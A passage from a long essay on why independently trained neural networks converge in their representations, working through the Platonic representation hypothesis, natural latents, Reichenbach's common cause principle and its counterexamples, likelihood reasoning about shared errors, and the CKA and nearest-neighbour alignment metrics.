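Dogs and wolves each account for 10% of events, so chance would put "dog, wolf" in 1% of the entries. It appears in 2%, twice as many, so its PMI is 1, using base-2 logarithms. Chance would put "dog, car" in 8%, but it appears in only 4%, so its PMI is −1. The PMI of "dog, dog" is 2.

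If the trainer mixes in one random pair for every two real ones, the constant is 1. The learner trained on pictures should then reach an inner product of 3 for dog with dog, 2 for dog with wolf and 0 for dog with car. It can do this with the lists (1.58, 0.71, 0) for the dog, (1.58, −0.71, 0) for the wolf and (0, 0, 1.08) for the car.

The other learner never receives a picture. But barks, howls and engine noise occur together exactly as often as dogs, wolves and cars do, so the same table of counts describes them. This learner might arrive at (0, 1.73, 0) for the bark, (0, 1.15, 1.29) for the howl and (1.08, 0, 0) for the engine. The entries are quite different from the first learner's, but the inner products are the same up to rounding, even though the two learners have exchanged no information.

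Only some tables of counts allow this. The inner product of two different lists can't exceed the average of their inner products with themselves, so no set of lists could reproduce the counts if dogs nearly always appeared next to wolves and hardly ever next to other dogs. Huh and colleagues therefore assume that the world is "smooth", which roughly means that an event recurs often enough near itself.

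They also tested the idea on real colours. They counted how often pairs of colours appear within four pixels of each other in small photographs, and arranged the colours so that pairs with a high PMI lay close together. They made similar arrangements from language models' representations of twenty colour words. All the arrangements roughly matched a standard colour space designed to reflect how similar colours look to people, even though the language models had learned from text alone.

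### When the senses are not one-to-one

The second step does not hold for real senses. Suppose the microphone on the mountain road is so poor that barks and howls sound the same on it. The dog and wolf rows of the table then merge into a single row for "animal noise". Animal noises make up 20% of events, so by chance 4% of the entries would pair one animal noise with another. The actual figure is 12%, which is three times as many, so the PMI is 1.58.

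| PMI of | camera | good microphone | poor microphone |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog and dog | 2 | 2 | 1.58 |
| dog and wolf | 1 | 1 | 1.58 |
| dog and car | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The learner with the poor microphone still agrees with the camera's learner about how animals relate to cars, but it can't tell dogs from wolves. A bigger network or a longer recording would not help, because the recordings don't contain the difference. The agreement about cars is exact only because dogs and wolves happen to avoid cars equally in this table. If wolves avoided them more, the learner with the poor microphone would learn a blend of the two values.

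Huh and colleagues accept this limit. They suggest that how closely two representations can align is limited by how much information the two kinds of data share and by the capacity of each model. They note that words can't convey everything about watching a total solar eclipse, and that it is hard to imagine a photograph that conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Consistent with this, they found that longer captions raised the alignment between language and vision models.

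However, one event can produce several different observations without causing problems. Suppose the camera catches each dog from the front or from the side, at random. Each view now makes up 5% of events and pairs with a wolf in 1% of the entries, where chance would give 0.5%. The ratio is still two, so the learner will treat the views as interchangeable. Variation that isn't random does cause problems. Pictures taken at night tend to come next to other pictures taken at night, so a learner trained on pictures will also group things by light, and a learner trained on sounds won't.

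The derivation also requires both senses to record the same sequence of events. The camera and the microphone do, because they stand beside the same road, but photographers and writers often record different events. People write about funerals far more often than they photograph them, for example, and the counts in a dataset reflect what people chose to record. Photographs and text will produce the same kernel only if photographers and writers make roughly similar choices, and where they do, the reason may be that both are human.

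Huh and colleagues say that an event may be any variable that indexes observations, "with no further physical meaning". The passing dog could be a physical animal or an episode in a universal consciousness, and the two learners would reach the same kernel either way. The derivation therefore supports the mental-source version as much as it supports a material world. It does weaken the case for the channel version, because it shows how two systems could agree in detail without any contact between them, so their agreement alone is no reason to suppose a channel exists.

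### Summaries that other minds would also need

This derivation covers one family of learners. AI alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is meant to apply to a much wider range of minds. It starts from the observation that most details of a system have no effect far away. To predict how one gear will move another, someone needs to know the first gear's angle but can ignore the jiggling of its atoms. The hypothesis is that most physical systems have small summaries of this kind, that many different sorts of mind will come to use roughly the same ones, and that these are largely the concepts people already have.

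Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem that bears on part of this. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, such as two regions of a gas. Each agent explains the connection between the parts with their own hidden variable, or "latent". The latent must account for the connection completely, so that once an agent knows its value, observing one part doesn't help them predict the other. Wentworth and Lorell call this condition mediation. They ask when Alice, without knowing which latent Bob uses, can be sure that hers is a function of his.

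They answer that Alice's latent must also satisfy a condition they call redundancy, meaning that she could work out its value from either part alone. The temperature of a gas comes close to meeting both conditions. Measuring any one region gives the temperature of the whole gas, and given the temperature, the motions of molecules in distant regions are almost independent.

Bob's latent explains the whole connection between the two regions, so it must capture whatever they have in common. That includes the temperature, since either region reveals it, so Bob's latent must determine the temperature. The argument also runs the other way. Bob could use the complete state of either region as his latent. If Alice's latent is to be a function of Bob's in both cases, each region alone must determine hers.

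The mountain road example fits this scheme. Suppose the two parts are the picture and the sound of one passing. With a good microphone, the event itself meets both conditions, because either recording is enough to tell whether a dog, a wolf or a car passed. With the poor microphone, only the coarser variable "animal or car" meets them. Alice may still distinguish dogs from wolves, but there is no guarantee that she can translate the distinction into Bob's concepts.

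The theorem also holds approximately. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias a thousand times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another thousand times. The second batch nearly always shows which side was more common in the first, leaving an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty. So knowing the coin's bias must leave an average of no more than about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side was more common, although it leaves roughly a full bit when the coin is nearly fair.

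Unlike the Platonic derivation, this theorem assumes nothing about how Alice and Bob learn. But it assumes that they already make the same predictions and divide the world into the same parts. Wentworth and Lorell also point out that some systems have no natural latent. Even when one exists, Bob may not represent it in a convenient form. His latent might include the temperature among a thousand other variables. He and Alice could then translate in principle, but they might score badly on a measure of alignment. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited bandwidth to favour natural latents, but they offer this only as an intuition.

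*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) examines what happens when two learners make nearly the same predictions. A transducer is a model with hidden states that gives the probability of each response the environment might make to an action. Cifuentes finds that, for transducers in general, even some simple environments permit models that behave identically but share no structure, even approximately. Within each of two restricted kinds, however, the smallest models of nearly the same behaviour all map approximately onto one common model, given some further conditions. In "predictive" transducers, the current state, the action and the response together fix the next state. "Linear" transducers represent states as vectors and permit something like negative probabilities. How far this result supports convergence depends on whether real networks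 contain models of these kinds. Cifuentes cites experiments that partly found the predictive kind, and knows of none that found the linear kind.

Human concepts suggest a similar mixture. Traditional navigators in the Pacific tracked a voyage by imagining how a third island, sometimes one that did not exist, moved against the stars. Western anthropologists, who were used to charts, struggled to understand this method. Both groups could predict when a canoe would reach land, but they used different concepts to do it, which counts against the idea that a shared world forces everyone to think the same way. The anthropologists eventually learned to translate between the two, which fits the more modest claim that concepts which predict the same things can be converted into each other.

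### From agreement to reality

Even if networks agree, what they agree on may not be true. Ramidi and Scharp distinguish five claims that they think Huh and colleagues treat as one.

| Thesis | Claim | What it presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| Representational alignment | Representations from different languages and other kinds of data have a common structure. | nothing further |
| Convergent alignment | The common structure is growing. | alignment |
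| Alignment accuracy | The common structure represents the world accurately. | alignment |
| Increasing accuracy | Its accuracy is growing. | accuracy |
| Platonic representation | It represents the *fundamental* structure of reality. | accuracy |

Ramidi and Scharp accept that there is a common structure, reject the claim that it is fundamental, and take no position on the other three claims. The table shows how little follows from agreement. Agreement can grow without accuracy improving, as when more newspapers copy a false report. To show that representations are accurate, someone has to compare them with the world and not only with each other. Huh and colleagues offer some evidence of this kind, reporting that language models which align better with vision models also do better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

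Ramidi and Scharp object to the claim about fundamental structure, pointing out that much of what people describe depends on the describer. They borrow an experiment from Locke. If one hand has been in warm water and the other in cold, the same room-temperature water will feel cold to the first and hot to the second. Measurement can mislead in a similar way. A rise from 5 to 10 degrees Celsius looks like a doubling of heat, but in Fahrenheit it is a rise from 41 to 50.

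Huh and colleagues' colour study is open to the same objection. The colour space they used for comparison is based on how similar colours look to humans, and a bee's version would be different. The photographs also store colour in three channels because human eyes have three kinds of colour receptor. So although the study may be a good example of agreement between pictures and text, it does little to show that networks reach the fundamental structure of reality.

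This objection does little to weaken the shared-reality account. On that account, the systems agree because they model the same things, and those things don't have to be fundamental. Dogs are not basic constituents of the universe, but they can still be the reason two networks agree about dogs.

Dragons are a more serious difficulty. Text and pictures both place them near serpents, although nobody has observed one. Ramidi and Scharp argue that Huh and colleagues' framework can't even describe this case, because the derivation starts with an event and treats each word or image as an observation of it. With dragons, there was no event to observe. The same is true of novels and of the many AI-generated images on social media.

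A defender of the framework can reply that people's stories and paintings of dragons are themselves part of reality. An event can then be an occasion when somebody brings up a dragon, which one person records with a word and another with a picture. People bring up dragons and serpents together more often than chance would predict, so the PMI is positive and the derivation still holds. Huh and colleagues could accept this reply, since they allow an event to be anything that indexes observations.

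But the common cause of the agreement is then a tradition that people passed on by copying one another, which is exactly what the shared-origin account proposes. And if storytelling and painting can align text with pictures of an animal that doesn't exist, some of the alignment over dogs may also come from the way people write about dogs and photograph them. We can't tell from the similarity between two representations of a dog how much of it is due to dogs themselves and how much to the people who depict them.

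The defender could answer that the real world also shaped how people imagine dragons. Painters gave them scales and coils because snakes have them, so real snakes help explain why dragons sit near serpents. That is fair, but snakes don't explain why dragons are said to guard treasure.

Ramidi and Scharp's own explanation is that the world shapes words and images through people's experience of it, which allows for both influences. On this view, a word can have a place in the common structure without referring to anything real, as long as it belongs to a system of representations that people built up through their experience of the world.

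An automatic camera in a forest can photograph a wolf without anyone choosing the subject, but it can photograph a dragon only if somebody puts up a picture of one. An experimenter could use this difference to test where agreement comes from. If the world produces the agreement about wolves, that agreement should survive when people no longer select the data. Ramidi and Scharp also suggest comparing representations from very different cultures. Dragons traditionally bring rain in China and burn villages in Europe. If people are the source of the agreement about dragons, the neighbours of "dragon" should vary between such traditions more than the neighbours of "dog" do.

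## What common-cause reasoning allows, and the criteria it gives

The test with forest cameras applies a general method, which is to remove or hold fixed one shared influence and see whether the agreement remains. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the classic account of the reasoning behind this method in *The Direction of Time* (1956). Hofer-Szabó quotes his short version in *The Common Cause Principle*: "If an improbable coincidence has occurred, there must exist a common ..." When both lamps in a room go out together, people suspect a fuse, because two bulbs rarely burn out at the same moment.

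### Reichenbach's conditions

Two events A and B are positively correlated if they occur together more often than they would if independent, so that P(A and B) is greater than P(A) × P(B). Reichenbach held that if neither of two such events causes the other, they must have an earlier common cause, C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) lists four conditions that C has to meet, in which the vertical bar (|) means "given".

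1. A and B are independent when C is present: P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C).
2. A and B are also independent when C is absent.
3. A is more probable with C than without it.
4. B is more probable with C than without it.

The first two conditions are what it means for C to screen off A from B.

Suppose two image networks sort photographs, half of which show a dog. C is the event that a photograph shows a dog, A is the event that the first network answers "dog", and B is the event that the second network answers "dog". Each network answers "dog" with probability 0.9 if there is a dog and 0.1 if there isn't.

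Overall, each network answers "dog" half the time, so if their answers were independent, both would do so for 0.25 of the photographs. Both actually do so for 0.81 of the photographs with dogs and 0.01 of those without, which averages to 0.41. But 0.81 is 0.9 × 0.9 and 0.01 is 0.1 × 0.1, so the answers are independent within each group. Someone who already knows whether a photograph shows a dog learns nothing about the first network's answer from the second's.

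When the first two conditions hold, the size of the excess follows from a short formula:

P(A and B) − P(A)P(B) = P(C)[1 − P(C)] × [P(A | C) − P(A | not C)] × [P(B | C) − P(B | not C)]

In the example, this is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.16, which is the difference between 0.41 and 0.25. The formula also gives zero if C is always present, so a common cause can explain a correlation only if it varies. If every photograph showed a dog, the dogs would still cause the answers, but the answers would not be correlated.

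The common-cause principle concerns patterns, not single coincidences. Reichenbach imagined a theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they sometimes share tainted food. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's figures, tainted food is present on about 88% of the nights when both are ill, and on the rest they are ill together by coincidence.

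### What a leftover correlation leaves open

Now suppose each network still recognises 90% of dogs, but both answer "dog" for 87% of dog photographs instead of 81%.

| Out of 100 photographs of dogs | If the dog screens off the answers | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| both answer "dog" | 81 | 87 |
| only the first does | 9 | 3 |
| only the second does | 9 | 3 |
| neither does | 1 | 7 |

The networks miss the same dogs far too often for the presence of a dog to be the only thing connecting their answers, but we can't tell from 0.87 what else connects them. Each of the following would produce exactly these figures.

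- One dog in seven is in deep shadow. Each network recognises 30% of the shadowed dogs, independently of the other, and all the rest.
- One dog in seven is standing in snow. Both networks learned from a collection in which most animals in snow were wolves, so each recognises only 30% of the dogs in snow, and all the rest.
- Someone has connected the computers by a cable, and the second network copies the first one's answer for two thirds of the dogs. Otherwise it answers independently.
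- The second network copies the first just as often, but through a non-physical medium.

The shadows illustrate the shared-reality account, the snow illustrates the shared-origin account, and the medium illustrates the channel version of the shared-mind account. The cable is an example of an ordinary leak.

An experimenter can tell some of these apart. If shadow is responsible, the correlation will disappear when the experimenter looks at shadowed and well-lit dogs separately. If a cable is responsible, the correlation will disappear when someone unplugs it. If there are two common causes, holding only one fixed will leave some of the correlation. A category can also be too coarse, as "dog" is here if the correlation depends on how easy the dog is to see.

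A variable can screen off two systems from each other without being their common cause. Suppose that one language model writes articles and another learns from them. The articles may screen off the second model from the first, but they are a link in a chain between the two. A chain and a common cause produce the same pattern of correlations. Telling them apart requires knowing whether the first model or the articles came first, or changing the first model and seeing whether the second changes.

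Holding the wrong thing fixed can even create a correlation. Suppose a bell rings whenever two fair coins land the same way up. The coins are independent, but anyone who records only the tosses on which the bell rings will find that the coins always agree. People who remember or publish only the striking coincidences between two systems select their evidence in the same way. To avoid this, they would have to decide which comparisons to count before seeing the answers.

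### Bread, sea levels and quantum particles

Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, devised the best-known everyday counterexample to Reichenbach's principle. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in Britain have both risen for a long time, but nobody thinks they have a common cause. In Sober's figures for eight successive years, both are below average in the first four years and above average in the last four. They are therefore above average together half the time, but if they were independent, they would be above average together only a quarter of the time, since each is above average half the time.

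San Pedro (2010), in *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices*, reviews two replies to Sober before giving his own. Kevin Hoover distinguishes an association in a sample from a correlation between probabilities, and argues that Sober has shown only an association. This is a natural defence, since each year's sea level depends heavily on the last one's, so eight years of data are not eight independent draws. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same defence might exclude Reichenbach's own example of the sick actors, because someone who is ill today is more likely to be ill tomorrow. Daniel Steel accepts that the correlation is genuine. He argues that it comes from mixing data from periods with different probabilities, and that it refutes the principle as stated.

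San Pedro observes that the date screens off sea levels from bread prices. Among the later years, both are always above average, so no correlation remains. He admits he can't make sense of a date as a cause, and suggests that the correlation is "purely formal" and needs no causal explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* states more generally that something can satisfy Reichenbach's conditions without being a common cause.

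Sober's example shows why comparing successive generations of neural networks can mislead. Scores on vision and language tests have both risen for years, so they would be correlated even if vision models and language models had nothing in common.

Arithmetic is like the case of the date. Suppose two pupils, one in Paris and one in Beijing, work through the same list of sums and make their few mistakes independently. Their answers will be correlated, and the correct answers will screen off one pupil's answers from the other's. But this doesn't make the number twelve a cause, any more than it makes the date one, so it doesn't show that the pupils are consulting numbers, in a universal Reason or anywhere else.

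Nancy Cartwright raised a different objection, using an imagined factory whose process produces a useful chemical 80% of the time and, whenever it does, also releases a pollutant. Neither product causes the other. Given the process, the two appear together with probability 0.8, but if the process screened them off from each other, that probability would be 0.64. If such a factory existed, a correlation could remain after accounting for the common cause, without a second cause or a channel between the effects. Clark Glymour replied that nobody has found such a factory. This is a good reply if the principle is a generalisation about the actual world, but not if it is meant to follow from the concept of a cause.

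In 1982, Bas van Fraassen used real cases from quantum mechanics, rather than an imaginary factory, against the principle. In one version, a source sends out pairs of particles in opposite directions. Each particle meets a detector that has three settings and flashes red or green. The two detectors always flash the same colour when they are on the same setting, but only a quarter of the time when they are on different settings.

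If a common cause at the source screens off the two flashes, it must fix the colour for every setting in advance. Otherwise, the two detectors would sometimes differ on the same setting. Each pair of particles must therefore carry one list of three colours, such as red, red, green. There are only two colours, so at least two of the three entries must be the same. Detectors on different settings, chosen at random, would then match at least a third of the time. They match only a quarter of the time, so no such list exists. This is a simple form of the theorem that the physicist John Bell proved in 1964.

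Defenders of the principle reply that the argument assumes one common cause for all the settings, when each correlation might have its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that mathematicians have found separate common causes that meet some weak further conditions. Stronger conditions rule them out, including that the hidden causes do not influence the experimenters' choices of settings and that, given the hidden cause, the setting at one detector makes no difference to the other. Nobody can test these conditions directly without observing the hidden causes.

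All this gives little support to the channel version. The setting of one detector doesn't change how often the other flashes red, so an experimenter can't use the particles to send a message. Engineers also design ordinary computers so that quantum effects don't disturb their calculations. An unexplained correlation between two networks would still need its own explanation.

Another weakness of the principle is that it can allow too many explanations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a probability model can always be enlarged to include an event that meets all four conditions for a given correlation. That event could be a passing state of a universal mind, but it could also be the mood of a demon. Anyone who proposes a common cause therefore has to say where and when it acts, or how to detect it without relying on the correlation it is meant to explain.

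### Useful and arbitrary similarities

Sober concluded that we should ask how probable the evidence is under each rival hypothesis, rather than demand a common cause for every correlation. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. A ratio of 1 means the evidence favours neither.

Sober applies this reasoning to similarities between species. Sharks and dolphins are both streamlined, but this is weak evidence that they share an ancestor, since any lineage of fast swimmers would probably evolve that shape. The tailbones found in both humans and monkeys are much stronger evidence, because humans have no tail to support and it would be odd for a separate lineage to develop a tailbone without one. Sober traces this reasoning to Darwin.

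A simple model with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that a trait has probability *p* of arising in a lineage, and that descendants always keep it. Two species will both have the trait with probability *p*² if they have separate origins, and with probability *p* if they share an ancestor, since it then has to arise only once. Common ancestry therefore makes the match 1/*p* times as probable as separate origins do. That is about 1.1 times for a streamlined body with *p* = 0.9, and 100 times for a useless remnant with *p* = 0.01.

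Languages provide similar evidence. English words that begin with "f" often have Spanish counterparts that begin with "p", as in "father" and "padre", "fish" and "pez", and "foot" and "pie". Nothing about fathers, fish or feet requires either sound, so the pattern is good evidence that the languages have a common ancestor. A regular correspondence is evidence of common descent even when the sounds are quite different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "du" in Latin corresponds to "erk" in Armenian, as in "duo" and "erku", the words for "two".

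A useful similarity can still be good evidence of a shared source if there were many equally useful alternatives. Every society that trades needs some way to write numbers, but it could use any set of marks. If two people schooled on different continents both write the sum of seven and five as "12", their agreement about the sum is weak evidence of a connection between their schools, but their shared notation is strong evidence that the schools inherited it from the same source.

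### The same mistake twice

Agreement on correct answers does little to show whether two systems share a source, just as a streamlined shape does little to show whether two swimming animals are closely related. Suppose that two systems each answer a certain kind of question correctly 95% of the time. If they are unconnected, both will be right with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. If they share a source so completely that they always give the same answer, both will be right with probability 0.95. Agreement on the correct answer is therefore only about 1.05 times as likely in the second case as in the first.

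Suppose both systems get a question wrong, and the 1,000 possible wrong answers are equally likely. Two unconnected systems will choose the same one with a probability of about 0.001. If they share a source, the probability might be 0.5. A matching error is then 500 times as probable with a shared source as without one.

A ratio of 500 multiplies the prior odds of a shared source by 500. If those odds were 1 to 1,000, they become 1 to 2, and the systems are still more likely to be unconnected. Further shared errors may make a shared source more likely than not, but only if they aren't repetitions of the same evidence, as ten errors from one badly printed page mostly would be.

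Some errors are also usually more tempting than others. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, though it costs five. They can make this mistake without copying each other. If one error attracts 40% of all wrong answers and the rest are spread evenly over the other 999 possible errors, two unconnected systems that are both wrong will make the same error about 16% of the time, and the ratio drops from 500 to about 3.

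Independent systems can make the same error because of the world they observe. A straight stick looks bent when half of it is under water, because light changes direction as it leaves the water. Two cameras from different manufacturers will record the same bend, and two networks with no common data or design may both report a bent stick. Their shared error is evidence that they observed the same kind of thing. A robot that ran a finger along the stick would not make the mistake, so one way to recognise such errors is to check with another sense.

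Even a genuine ratio of 500 favours a shared source over none without identifying the source, because a misprinted textbook, a common ancestor and a non-physical channel would all lead two systems to the same strange mistake. If the mistake appears in a book that both systems learned from, the book explains it and there is no reason to add a non-physical channel. Shared errors would support the channel explanation if they didn't appear in any common material and neither the world nor the systems' design made them likely.

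### When drinkers see the same snakes

Being built alike can also lead systems to agree about an object that isn't there. The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad, in *Religion, philosophy and psychical research*, considers this possibility for religious mystics, whose reports have a common core in many times and places. He asks whether mystics are in contact with a part of reality that other people miss or all share a delusion, and he compares them with three other groups.

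Trained microscopists agree about the fine structure of cells, which untrained people can't see. Heavy drinkers "of all races" eventually see snakes or rats in their bedrooms. In an imaginary population of blind people, a few gain sight and agree about colours.

The drinkers who see rats and snakes show that people across cultures can agree without there being an external object. They have similar nervous systems, and alcohol disturbs those systems in similar ways. Broad explains that if the rats and snakes were real, sober people who were there could see them, fox terriers would get excited and cheese would disappear. Nobody observes any of this, so our conclusion doesn't rest only on the drinkers being in a minority.

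We know enough about lenses to see why a microscope should reveal structure rather than invent it. Newly sighted people can't prove to a blind person that colours exist, but they can predict what he will feel if he walks in a certain direction, and he can check. Once many such predictions have been right, it is reasonable to give some weight to their reports of colours.

Broad concedes that the mystics' case is weaker than the microscopists', because the same methods of training and meditation would probably produce similar experiences whether or not those experiences were accurate. He still concludes that people should provisionally accept what the mystics agree on, as they do with ordinary perception, unless there is a positive reason to think it a delusion.

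That seems to give the agreement too much weight. If similar brains and training would make the mystics' agreement about equally probable whether or not they perceive something real, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the agreement adds almost no evidence. Ordinary perception has better support, because people constantly act on it and find out when they are wrong. Broad's comparison with the newly sighted helps the mystics' case more, because it requires their claims to lead to something other people can check. He suggests that the ethical discoveries of religious founders might count, though he finds it hard to say how much.

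Neural networks have shared machinery, which may be why even untrained ones can score highly on alignment. A high score between two networks of similar design could therefore come from that machinery rather than from the world. To rule this out, an experimenter can add a network of a very different design to the comparison, or test a prediction about the world that will fail if the networks are wrong.

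### When one more agreeing system adds evidence

How much each additional system strengthens the evidence from agreement depends on whether it fails independently of the others. If three instruments each have a 10% chance of giving a misleading result, and they fail independently, the chance that all three mislead is 0.1%. If they fail for the same reason, that chance may be as high as 10%, in which case the second and third instruments add nothing.

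Schupbach argues in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* that independence is the wrong thing to look for, and illustrates this with the history of Brownian motion. In 1827, the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He first suspected that the motion was peculiar to the pollen of *Clarkia pulchella*, the plant he was studying, but pollen from other plants moved too. A vital force in living matter remained a possible explanation until he saw the same motion in powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx. Later experimenters changed the liquid, the container and the lighting. By the early twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin could conclude that the motion came from invisible movements within the liquid.

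These experiments were far from independent. They shared most of their equipment and procedure, so success in one made success in the next more likely. Schupbach argues that each was still valuable because it could rule out a rival explanation that the earlier ones had not. On his account, a new result adds support for a hypothesis if the hypothesis would lead us to expect the result and some surviving rival would lead us to expect its absence.

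Suppose nine language models trained on internet text agree about how wolves resemble dogs. A tenth model trained on the same text will probably agree too, whether the agreement comes from the animals themselves or from how people write about them. If the probability is 0.9 under both hypotheses, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the tenth model's agreement favours neither. Now suppose a network learns only from automatic cameras in forests. Its probability of agreeing with the others might be 0.8 if the animals are the cause and 0.1 if human writing is. Agreement from this one network would then give a likelihood ratio of 8 in favour of the animals.

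The best system to add depends on which rival explanation hasn't been ruled out. If it is shared design, the best addition is a network with a different design, even if it learns from the same text as the others. If it is a non-physical channel, varying the data and design won't help, because the channel might connect any two systems. The experimenter would need a case where the ordinary explanations predict no agreement and the channel explanation predicts some.

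*Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) examines the limits of Schupbach's account when the results come from models rather than experiments. Neural networks present a practical difficulty of this kind because it is hard to change only one thing about them. Brown could replace pollen with powdered stone and leave almost everything else the same, but a network that learns from sound instead of pictures usually also needs a different design and training task. If it disagrees with the other networks, any of these changes might be the reason.

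### What each account predicts

A test can favour the channel version over its rivals only if the content is something neither system could have learned by ordinary means. Suppose two networks have finished training and run on separate, sealed computers. In each round, a device draws a number from 1 to 1,000 and hides it, and both networks try to guess it. On the ordinary accounts, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right.

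The two guesses might match more often than that for other reasons; for example, both networks might guess 42 too often. The experimenter can correct for this by comparing one network's guesses with the other's from different rounds. A shared bias will produce matches as often between rounds as within them. A medium that carries content from one network to the other should produce extra matches within a round, even when both guesses are wrong. If the medium also gives access to the hidden number, more guesses should be correct. The computers must use different random seeds (the numbers from which programs generate their "random" choices), because a shared seed would also produce extra matches within a round.

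The mental-source version makes the same predictions as the shared-reality account, unless its proponents add that the universal mind also reveals things to the systems in some additional way. The single-subject version's predictions are less clear. If the one thinker has full access to its own thoughts, the systems should agree about everything, but they don't. If barriers divide the thinker, how much the systems should agree depends on what the barriers let through.

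More than one account can be true, so each row of the table gives the prediction if only that account is true. "Chance" means no more agreement than the null baseline.

| Account | Truths | Fictions | Arbitrary choices | With no common data | Content neither could have learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance or faulty measurement | chance | chance | chance | chance | chance |
| Shared reality | high | chance, except where real things inspired the fiction | chance | high, if both systems' data record the same features of the world | chance |
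| Shared origin | high | high, if the shared materials contain the fiction | high, if data, design or ancestry favour one choice | lower, though shared design may leave some | chance |
| Shared mind: channel | high | high, even if only one system has met the fiction | high, even with different origins | high | above chance |
| Shared mind: mental source | as for shared reality | as for shared reality | as for shared reality | as for shared reality | chance, unless the mind reveals it directly |
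| Shared mind: single subject | depends on the barriers | depends on the barriers | depends on the barriers | depends on the barriers | depends on the barriers |

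## Measurements of agreement between trained networks

Most of the accounts predict that separately trained networks will agree about dogs and wolves, so a score above chance is only weak evidence for one account over another. The amount of agreement could be more informative, but it is hard to establish. On scales where 1 means perfect agreement, published results range from less than 0.01 to almost 1. The studies compare different kinds of networks and count different things as agreement.

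### Two ways to score agreement

Most recent studies use mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. A researcher gives two networks the same *n* items and finds each item's *k* nearest neighbours in each network. The score is the fraction of neighbours the two networks share, averaged over all items. To compare a vision model with a language model, the researcher uses captioned photographs, giving the vision model only the photographs and the language model only the captions.

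Here is an invented case with five captioned photographs and *k* = 2.

| Item | Nearest two photographs | Nearest two captions | Fraction shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| wolf | husky, polar bear | husky, polar bear | 1 |
| husky | wolf, polar bear | wolf, sledge | 0.5 |
| polar bear | wolf, husky | wolf, husky | 1 |
| sledge | bicycle, polar bear | husky, bicycle | 0.5 |
| bicycle | sledge, polar bear | sledge, husky | 0.5 |

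The average is 0.7, and unrelated networks would score 0.5. The captions put the husky near the sledge because people write about them together, while the photographs put the polar bear near the sledge because both appear against snow. The bicycle isn't really related to anything else in the collection, but it still gets two neighbours.

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the whole table of similarities instead. The researcher first adjusts each network's table so that every row and column adds up to zero. If K and L are the adjusted tables, then

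CKA = Σ K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ* / √(Σ K*ᵢⱼ*² × Σ L*ᵢⱼ*²)

where each sum runs over all pairs of items. The result is 1 if one table is a scaled copy of the other. The earlier pair of networks that represented a dog as (1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) score 0.997, although one gave wolf and car a similarity of 0 and the other gave them 0.36.

CKA takes account of pairs of unrelated items, whereas neighbour overlap ignores them. Huh and colleagues preferred neighbour overlap partly because the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. They also report that their first attempts with CKA showed only a very weak trend, so their main result depended on the choice of measure.

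### The first large comparison

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models with one another, using 1,000 photographs of places and the ten nearest neighbours of each photograph. They also tested every model on 19 classification tasks, and counted a task as solved if the model did at least 80% as well as the best of the 78. Models that solved many tasks were closely aligned with one another, while those that solved few varied much more.

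Sixty of the 78 networks were ResNets, a long-established family of image models, trained with contrastive methods on many different collections of real and synthetic pictures. The comparison varied the data much more than the design. It is good evidence that more competent networks agree more, but they might agree because of the world, because of their common design, or because people took the photographs they learned from.

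To compare models across types of data, the team used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They scored every layer of each vision model against every layer of each language model and kept the highest score for the pair. Language models that were better at predicting web text also aligned better with vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. The CLIP models' high alignment fell after further training to sort pictures into categories. A network's training task therefore affects its score, as the shared-origin account would predict.

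The scores reached only 0.16, which means that a picture and its caption shared about 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences between the models.

### Why bigger networks score higher by chance

Agreement scores rise with capability, but this may be an artifact of size, because more capable models also tend to be wider and deeper. Gröger and colleagues worked out how much width and depth can each raise the score of two networks that have nothing in common.

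Width affects CKA scores because of accidental correlations. Suppose one network represents each of *n* items with *d*₁ random numbers, and another uses *d*₂. Each position in the first network's lists will correlate slightly with each position in the second's. If the numbers are standardised, the square of this correlation averages about 1/(*n* − 1). Squares can't cancel out, so the total over all *d*₁ × *d*₂ pairs of positions is about *d*₁*d*₂/(*n* − 1). CKA's division leaves a chance score roughly proportional to width divided by the number of items. In the comparison of vision and language models, this ratio ranged from 0.19 to 8.

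The dog, wolf and car example shows how large the effect can be. There are six ways to pair the three items in one network with the three in the other. The average CKA over all six is 0.60, so the correct pairing's score of 0.997 is much less remarkable than it seems.

Neighbour overlap largely avoids this problem, because its chance baseline, *k*/(*n* − 1), doesn't depend on width. With *k* = 10 and *n* = 1,024, the baseline is about 0.0098, so the score of 0.16 is about 16 times as high.

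Depth raises both kinds of score because deeper networks have more pairs of layers that could match by chance. Two networks with 24 and 32 layers have 768 such pairs. Gröger and colleagues show that the resulting excess in the score can grow with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which is slow but not negligible. In their simulations with layers of pure noise, networks with 128 layers had clearly higher best scores than networks with two.

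Their correction by shuffling deals with width and depth together, in four steps.

1. Shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the photographs, using the same shuffle for every layer.
2. Score every pair of layers again and keep the highest score.
3. Repeat this many times, and find the threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed.
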